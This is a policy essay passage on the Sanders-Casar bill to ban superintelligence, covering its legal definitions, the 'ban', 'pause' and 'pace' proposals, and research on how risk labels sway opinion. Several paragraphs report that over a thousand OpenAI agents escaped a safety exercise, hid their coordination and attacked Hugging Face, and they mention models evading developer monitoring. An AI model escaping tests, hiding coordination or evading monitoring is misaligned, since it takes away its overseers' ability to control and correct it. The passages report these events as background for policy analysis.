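Under the first test in the Sanders and Casar bill, whether a model that cannot see qualifies as superintelligence depends on which list of abilities or tasks a court uses. If the court used the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues took from intelligence tests, a model that beat people at all of them except vision would exceed people in most domains. If it used tasks from real jobs, the same model might not meet the test, because surgeons, drivers and electricians all need to see. The phrase "domains or tasks" lets a prosecutor choose whichever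 list better supports the case.

The court would also have to decide which people to compare the model with. A model might outperform the average adult in nine areas but the best specialist in only two. Earlier disputes about AGI involved much the same choice between median and expert performance, but carried no risk of a prison sentence.

A model that fails a test because it cannot count chairs might pass if its developer connected a separate program that can. Under the sponsors' summary, which covers anything that "can easily be modified" to reach the standard, the model would be illegal even before the developer connected the program. A system that only proves theorems would fall outside the main definition, but it would still have a precursor characteristic if its mathematics greatly sped up AI research.

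### A thousand ordinary agents

A single AI agent might be about as good as a competent professional, while a thousand copies that divide the work and check one another's results outperform any person at most tasks. Bostrom would consider the group a possible collective superintelligence, at least if the margin were large enough. The bill's word "system" can probably cover the group too, since a system may consist of many models and the software that coordinates them.

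Large teams of agents already exist. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that in the attack on the model-sharing company Hugging Face, over a thousand OpenAI agents escaped from a safety exercise and hid their coordination. That doesn't make them superintelligent, but an inspector who tested one agent at a time would have learned little about what the group could do.

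It is unclear who would have broken the law. The developer sold an agent that is legal by itself, and a customer rented a thousand copies. If running more copies counts as an easy modification, the developer was guilty from the first sale. If it doesn't, the offender is whoever assembled the copies into a team, perhaps without knowing that the team was illegal.

Comparing many agents with one person is also lopsided, because any large company outperforms a single employee at most tasks. A thousand agents should perhaps be compared with a thousand people. A team of agents that outperforms one lawyer is unremarkable, but one that outperforms a large law firm, a hospital and a university department would be close to what the sponsors fear. The definition, as Stan describes it, refers only to human cognitive performance and doesn't specify how many people the agents should be compared with.

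### Could a court apply it?

These questions matter because people who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what Sanders and Casar call a "corporate death penalty". Reason points out that the criminal provisions cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. Recklessness generally means knowing about a serious risk and going ahead anyway, so a developer could be liable for a model that turned out more capable than intended.

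American courts can strike down a criminal law that doesn't give people fair warning of what it forbids. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened defendants' sentences if their earlier crimes posed "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and guess how dangerous it was. Deciding whether a characteristic "could lead to" superintelligence requires more guesswork, because a judge would have to predict from what a model does today whether it could lead to a machine nobody has seen. The list of six traits helps because a judge can at least check whether a model has one of them.

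Supporters can reasonably reply that vague criminal laws can work. The Sherman Act of 1890 made it a crime to conspire in "restraint of trade", and judges gave the phrase a usable meaning by deciding many cases over decades. But people who want to ban superintelligence think the first case might come too late. The sponsors compare their penalties with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, but superintelligence has no equivalent to uranium enrichment, which an inspector can measure.

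A specialised agency would do better than a jury. The bill's new Department of Artificial Intelligence could publish a list of tests, specify which people it compares models with, and explain how to test a group of agents. Once it had, a court would mostly decide whether the developer had followed those rules. Without those rules, the main definition would probably lead to disputes between expert witnesses and few convictions.

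A court could easily apply another part of the bill, which would make companies stop work on advanced systems until the department is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Stan reports that these are systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. This threshold, the same as the AI Act's, would catch many mediocre models. Although the bill is named after superintelligence, in the short run it would mostly stop work on systems that nobody considers superintelligent.

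### "Ban", "pause" and "pace"

*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, uses "permanently ban" for superintelligence and "temporarily pause" for advanced AI. The two terms attracted different supporters. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) wanted an AI agency and accepted that a pause might be necessary, perhaps for years, but he opposed the bill because the ban was permanent and unilateral. He also noticed that Sanders's post on the day of the announcement mentioned only the pause.

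The 2025 statement would have allowed its prohibition to be lifted if two conditions were met, but the bill's ban has no such conditions. Some AI company employees still endorsed the bill, and Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes one from OpenAI and one from Google DeepMind. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the same danger, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but asked for "a more measured approach". Bannon had signed the statement and attended an AI conference with Sanders that month, but the story mentions no support for the bill from him or any Republican in Congress. The statement's one-sentence prohibition had attracted people from both parties more easily than the bill, which would also create a new cabinet department.

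The term "pace" comes from inside the AI industry. In July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, and Axios later reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had supported him. At the UN, Secretary-General António Guterres spoke of "the responsible pacing of AI", as Borenstein recorded.

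In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. A laboratory would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, still called the plan "regulatory capture", so the milder term did not win White House support.

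| Remedy | What stops | When it may resume | Who gathered behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition, 2025 statement | Development of superintelligence | After scientific consensus and public support | Scientists, clergy, celebrities, left and right |
| Ban, 2026 bill | Superintelligence and "precursor" systems | Never | Progressives, some AI company staff |
| Pause, 2026 bill | Training above 10^25 operations | When the new department has staff and rules | The same, with qualified sympathy from Marcus |
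| Pace, Amodei's plan | Training the government blocks; briefly, use of a much stronger model to build the next | After a fixed wait or a successful review | Heads of rival laboratories backed his September call |

These remedies differ mainly in what happens if nobody acts. Under a ban or a pause, work stays stopped until somebody gives permission. Under Amodei's plan, work continues, apart from the compulsory wait, unless the government intervenes. That probably explains why competing companies could support pacing. Sanders seemed to be answering those companies when he said that if you're racing towards a cliff, "you hit the brakes" rather than just ease off the accelerator.

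The words are a less reliable guide to how long restrictions would last. The bill's pause ends when a department is fully staffed, so a president who disliked AI could prolong it by leaving posts empty, and one who liked AI could end it quickly by filling them with allies. Amodei's period of 60 to 90 days, during which a laboratory may not use its new model for a particular purpose, is effectively a pause, though it isn't called one.

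By November, the people using "ban" and those using "pace" had partly converged on the same activity, the use of AI to build better AI. Casar posted "Ban RSI" and told a podcast that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement might attract Republicans, according to Reason. The staff letter was about automated AI development, and Amodei's waiting period applies when one model helps to build its successor. All of them are worried about the loop Good described in 1965. It may be easier to regulate than superintelligence, because it is something laboratories do rather than a level a machine reaches. But the Sanders and Casar bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and doesn't define it. Any law that did would have to distinguish it from the ordinary use of AI to write code, which the same laboratories depend on.

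## "Existential risk", "doomer" and other labels: effects on credibility

People who want to restrict superintelligence first have to convince others that the danger is real, and both they and their opponents think word choice affects whether they succeed. Advocates worry that "existential risk" sounds like a film plot, while opponents call them "doomers". Much of what people believe about these labels is asserted without evidence. Keller, for example, complained in 2024 that Rishi Sunak, Joe Biden and others had taken up the AI industry's hype, without quoting any of their speeches. A few researchers, however, have run proper experiments.

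### The same software under different names

*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments, with more than three-quarters of the participants in Britain. In the first, 397 people each saw one of ten terms and rated what it brought to mind on a scale from 1 to 5. Those shown "artificial intelligence" rated it as less controllable by humans than those shown "computer program" did (3.52 against 3.91), and more like a human mind (2.39 against 1.76). But the term made no significant difference to how well participants expected the system to perform, compared with a person, on 13 tasks, including reading X-rays and predicting whether offenders would reoffend.

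In the second experiment, 622 people read about a worker. In one version, a system rated his performance from recordings of his calls, and in the other, it told him which machine part to check. Within each version, only the system's name varied, except that one group read about a human manager instead. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Who or what decides | Fairness, rating Chris | Trust, rating Chris | Fairness, assigning work | Trust, assigning work |
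|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 3.00 | 2.48 | 5.62 | 4.94 |
| Computer program | 3.15 | 2.66 | 5.91 | 5.28 |
| Automated system | 3.41 | 2.77 | 5.89 | 4.86 |
| Algorithm | 3.74 | 3.06 | 5.73 | 4.73 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 4.05 | 3.67 | 5.56 | 4.60 |
| Human manager | 5.80 | 4.61 | 5.96 | 5.38 |

When the system rated Chris, calling it an "algorithm" instead of "artificial intelligence" raised its fairness score by about 0.7 points and its trust score by about 0.6. The difference between "artificial intelligence" and "computer program" was small enough to be due to chance. The system's task mattered far more than its name, since the "artificial intelligence" scored 2.6 points higher on fairness for assigning work than for judging it. No name was reassuring in every case. People trusted the "statistical model" more than any other software to rate Chris, but less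 than any other to assign his work. Each group had only 40 to 48 people, so these figures are rough.

These results give little evidence that a legislature can calm people by renaming what it regulates. The closest term in the experiment to Colorado's new "automated decision-making technology" was "automated system", which did not score significantly better than "artificial intelligence".

### "Killer robots" in surveys

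Critics accused the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots of scaring the public with its name, which the campaigners had chosen mostly to interest the press. In 2013 Charli Carpenter, a political scientist who studied the campaign, tested the accusation in a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans and reported the results on Duck of Minerva. One question referred to "lethal robots" for half the respondents and "robotic weapons" for the rest. Another named either the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" or a campaign to ban "fully autonomous weapons". Most people opposed the weapons and supported a campaign whatever the wording, and the differences between wordings were within the margin of error.

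With 500 people in each group, a gap of up to about six percentage points could easily arise by chance, so the survey rules out a large effect but not a small one. It is also evidence against the opposite theory, that the phrase makes people take the subject less seriously.

Carpenter and Kevin Young published a fuller analysis in 2018, which they summarised for the political science site Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which science-fiction films and programmes they had seen. Half answered this question before the ones about weapons, to prompt them to think about films, and half answered it afterwards. Neither the order nor the phrase "killer robots" had a significant effect across the whole sample. People who had watched a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if they had just answered questions about it. This is weaker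 evidence, because they chose what to watch and people who like science fiction may differ in other ways. The 2013 and 2018 analyses may also use the same survey, in which case they count as one result.

Facts about the situation do change people's minds. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, Horowitz (2016) varied the circumstances instead of the weapons' name in two survey experiments. Americans became more willing to develop autonomous weapons if other countries or armed groups were doing so, and more willing to use them if that would protect American troops. Horowitz later told an audience that people's moral qualms disappeared once they heard that adversaries already had the technology, according to The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*.

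The dispute that followed was partly legal. The Martens Clause of 1899 appeals to "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers a method of war, and campaigners argued that autonomous weapons went against it. In *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), Carpenter replied that Horowitz's survey did not measure conscience. She had a point, because someone can find a weapon repugnant and still want it if an enemy has one. But a politician deciding whether to support a ban will hear about the enemy, so Horowitz's version is probably more useful for predicting policy.

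### Warnings of catastrophe

Recent experiments on AI also find that a text's content matters more than its wording. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 815 responses from Americans recruited online. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages. Some texts used humanlike language, such as the claim that nobody understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do". Others gave the same information in plainer terms, such as "the mechanisms behind them".

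When the team combined the results for language models and recommendation systems, 12 of 13 outcomes favoured the conclusion that humanlike wording made little or no difference, and the thirteenth was inconclusive.

A separate group of 97 people read articles about the dangers of AI, including one that compared its potential power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and trusted safety testing less. Surprisingly, the evidence was inconclusive on whether they worried more about losing control of AI. This part of the study had no comparison group, but it shows that a single reading can shift some opinions.

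A test by advocates of stronger AI rules suggests that talking about extinction is a poor way to get the public to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. The abstract ranks existential risk last in every demographic group, but the paper's results place it fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

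The messages differed in subject as well as wording, so the results can't isolate the effect of the word "existential". They also depend on the particular messages used: one badly received sentence about an AI therapist dragged down the whole mental-health theme. Because the method forces a ranking, a theme can come last even if most people find it fairly convincing. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, in which headlines about existential risk made people take that risk more seriously, are quite compatible with a low ranking, since many people believe in the danger without giving it much priority. Jain (2026) reports in *NEW POLL* that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, while 6% of all voters put AI among their top two issues.

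None of these studies tests whether two groups respond differently to the same danger when one group sees it called "existential" and the other "catastrophic", and none compares "AGI" with "advanced AI". The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* comes close. Its pollsters asked about "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI instead of "AGI" and "superintelligence", but they didn't ask anyone about the usual terms, so the poll can't show whether the substitution changed any answers.

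Support for a ban on more powerful AI systems seems to depend heavily on the alternative offered. In *The AI Safety Majority*, a 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, 21% chose a ban over compulsory safety standards, while 63% chose a temporary ban over no regulation. The word "temporary" may have raised support, but it is unlikely to explain the full 42-point gap.

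Almost all of this research concerns the general public, mainly in America, and lawmakers may react differently. Research on officials is scarce. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which surveyed them in 2022 and 2023, found only one earlier study of American policymakers' opinions on AI, a survey of 690 local officials. Such surveys record what officials think but don't test whether a different term would change their views. The best evidence on that question is what officials have said and when.

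### From "extinction" to "national security"

On 30 May 2023 the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement declaring that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) quotes it in full. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the statement, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

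The sentence doesn't contain the word "existential", which philosophers apply to a permanent collapse of civilisation or a dictatorship that nobody can ever overthrow, as well as to extinction. People who write about AI are often less careful with the term. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* gives the example of a 2023 article by Bengio that seems to treat "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms.

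British officials had started to use "existential" shortly before the statement came out. On 24 May 2023 Sunak, then prime minister, met the same three company heads, and Downing Street reported that they had discussed risks including "existential threats". The statement then gave politicians a sentence to quote. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said in June that the world should take the scientists' warnings seriously. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the sentence out in her annual address to the European Parliament in September. Sunak quoted it in a speech on 26 October, but added that nobody needed to lose sleep over the risk at that point.

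Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, used "existential" differently in a speech in London on 1 November. She acknowledged the threats to humanity's existence, then described an elderly man who loses his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm and asked, "is that not existential for him?" She was using a word that had favoured the first kind of risk to argue for dealing with the second.

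Official documents used other words from the beginning. The declaration governments signed at Bletchley Park that same day mentions "catastrophic" harm. In Seoul six months later, companies promised to manage "severe" risks. California's SB 53 uses "catastrophic risk", and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 refers to "national security risks".

Drafters had a good reason to choose "catastrophic" over "existential", because the milder word gives a law wider scope. A law limited to threats to humanity's survival would not cover a model that could help somebody kill a million people. "Catastrophic" can be defined by a numerical threshold, as in SB 53, and anything that threatened extinction would easily exceed it. This is a better reason than the one advocates tend to assume, that "existential" sounded like science fiction, though that may also have played a part.

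"National security" is a different kind of substitute because it indicates which officials should deal with a risk, not how bad the risk is. It also suits Republican politics. In Trippenbach and colleagues' test, messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. The choice of term probably also reflected the change of government in Washington, since the new administration had campaigned against its predecessor's AI policy and wanted to describe its own differently.

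### "Doomer", "science fiction" and "regulatory capture"

Before the current argument about AI, "doomer" was a 2000s name for someone who expected civilisation to collapse when oil ran short. AI researchers were meanwhile half-jokingly asking one another for their "P(doom)", the probability they gave to a catastrophe caused by AI. *Why do Experts Disagree* cites answers as far apart as Roman Yampolskiy's 99% and Yann LeCun's practically zero. "Doomer" obscures such differences because it can describe either someone who is certain of disaster or someone who thinks a 5% chance justifies a law.

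David Sacks, an investor, used the label while serving as President Trump's "AI czar". On 9 August 2025 he wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong". He argued that the doomers had expected one company's model to start improving itself and leave all the others behind, but that several companies were close together and kept overtaking one another. This was a fair description of the market at the time, but a less convincing reason to stop worrying about self-improvement, since several companies can automate their research at once.

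Politicians who call a concern "science fiction" usually mean that they have more urgent things to do. In May 2023 Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a master's degree in AI, told NPR how much time he spent explaining to colleagues that the main dangers would not come from "evil robots with red lasers coming out of their eyes". In September 2024, shortly before he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom made the same argument more politely, distinguishing "demonstrable" risks from "hypothetical" ones and saying he couldn't solve for everything.

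Some sceptics go further and argue that films created the fear. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk, records the claim that the public's fear comes from cultural conditioning rather than rational assessment. Young and Carpenter's results suggest that this is true of a few enthusiasts at most. Even if it were true of everyone, that would not show whether AI is dangerous. Newsom's argument is stronger, because a legislature that passes rules against imagined harms may get them badly wrong. But it depends on what has been demonstrated so far, which an incident can quickly change.

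"Regulatory capture" is an accusation about motives. Economists use the term when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it, for example by supporting requirements that only big companies can afford. In October 2025, after Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay about his fear of AI, Sacks accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

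Sacks kept to this position in 2026. When Dario Amodei called for a slowdown that September, Sacks told CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). He also asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down. Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, thought this question had exposed the companies. After Amodei published his detailed plan in November, Sacks again alleged "regulatory capture", according to VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*.

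Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, explains that Sacks wanted product liability to discipline AI companies instead of a system of official approval. Under product liability, a company pays for the harm its products cause, so it has a reason to be careful without an official deciding in advance which models are safe. Constantin notes that the EU has already chosen strict liability, under rules that start on 9 December 2026. The EU also has the AI Act, so the two approaches can coexist.

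Liability works best for harms that a company can afford to pay for. No company could compensate the victims of a pandemic, and a court can act only after one has happened. A laboratory that chose to slow down alone would probably lose customers and staff to its rivals, which is why the companies want a rule that binds all of them. Sacks's suspicion is still reasonable. The best evidence for it is Anthropic's leaked bill, which would have made models hard to block.

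People who want strict regulation also distrust Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but noted that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares. He asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and wants somebody other than Amodei to set the pace. Sacks, who also distrusts Anthropic, concludes instead that Washington should do less. Calling a proposal "regulatory capture" can therefore discredit it, but legislators can't tell from the phrase whether to replace it with a weaker rule or a stronger one.

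### Did the events of 2026 change what officials say?

Several officials do talk differently now.

| Speaker | Earlier | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Obernolte | May 2023: the main dangers won't come from "evil robots" | July: his FRONTIER Act makes "loss of control" a reportable incident |
| Gavin Newsom | September 2024: separates "demonstrable" from "hypothetical" risks | November: his office announces "next steps on mandatory safety standards" |
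| António Guterres | June 2023: urges the world to heed warnings of an "existential threat" | September: calls for "responsible pacing" |
| David Sacks | October 2025: "regulatory capture" | November: "regulatory capture" |

Obernolte's position has changed most clearly, and events probably contributed to that, as they did for his co-sponsor, Lori Trahan. But he hasn't contradicted himself, because a model can evade its developer's monitoring without resembling the laser-eyed robots of science fiction. Newsom began to shift earlier, when he signed SB 53 in September 2025.

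Senator Richard Blumenthal's position also changed before 2026. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, he read out Sam Altman's old warning that superhuman machine intelligence threatened humanity's existence, and suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs. By September 2025, he was co-sponsoring Josh Hawley's bill on superintelligence.

Some politicians have become blunter. Bernie Sanders now speaks of a 10% or 20% chance of extinction in interviews, according to a comment on *Voters are surprisingly open to talking about AI risk*, a LessWrong post about canvassing. Guterres, by contrast, has moved from naming the danger to naming a remedy. The White House has changed least. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the industry's September warnings as "slamming into political intransigence in Washington". A month later, Curi's *Washington's message to AI execs*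 (2026) reported that lawmakers and the White House were losing patience with AI leaders and saw them as a political liability.

People still use the label "science fiction", but they apply it to different things. In September the technology writer Andrew Sharp called a viral account of the hack by OpenAI's agents a "sci-fi rendition". Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, accepted that the agents had broken out of a test and that anxiety about AI was rational, but he found the way people were talking about it absurd.

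Focus groups that summer suggest why an incident can persuade people when a warning doesn't. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, in July and August, in which conservatives and liberals reacted to scripts about AI risk. The July script relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Altman and Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. The August script told the story of the Hugging Face attack instead. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. They brought up *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* themselves, but the comparison no longer made the danger seem imaginary.

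This was not a controlled experiment, because the researchers changed other parts of the script between rounds. They were also looking for messages that would build support for regulation. One of their July findings suggests that the argument does not depend entirely on credibility. Participants supported all six policies in the script, including government testing and compulsory incident reports, whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe.
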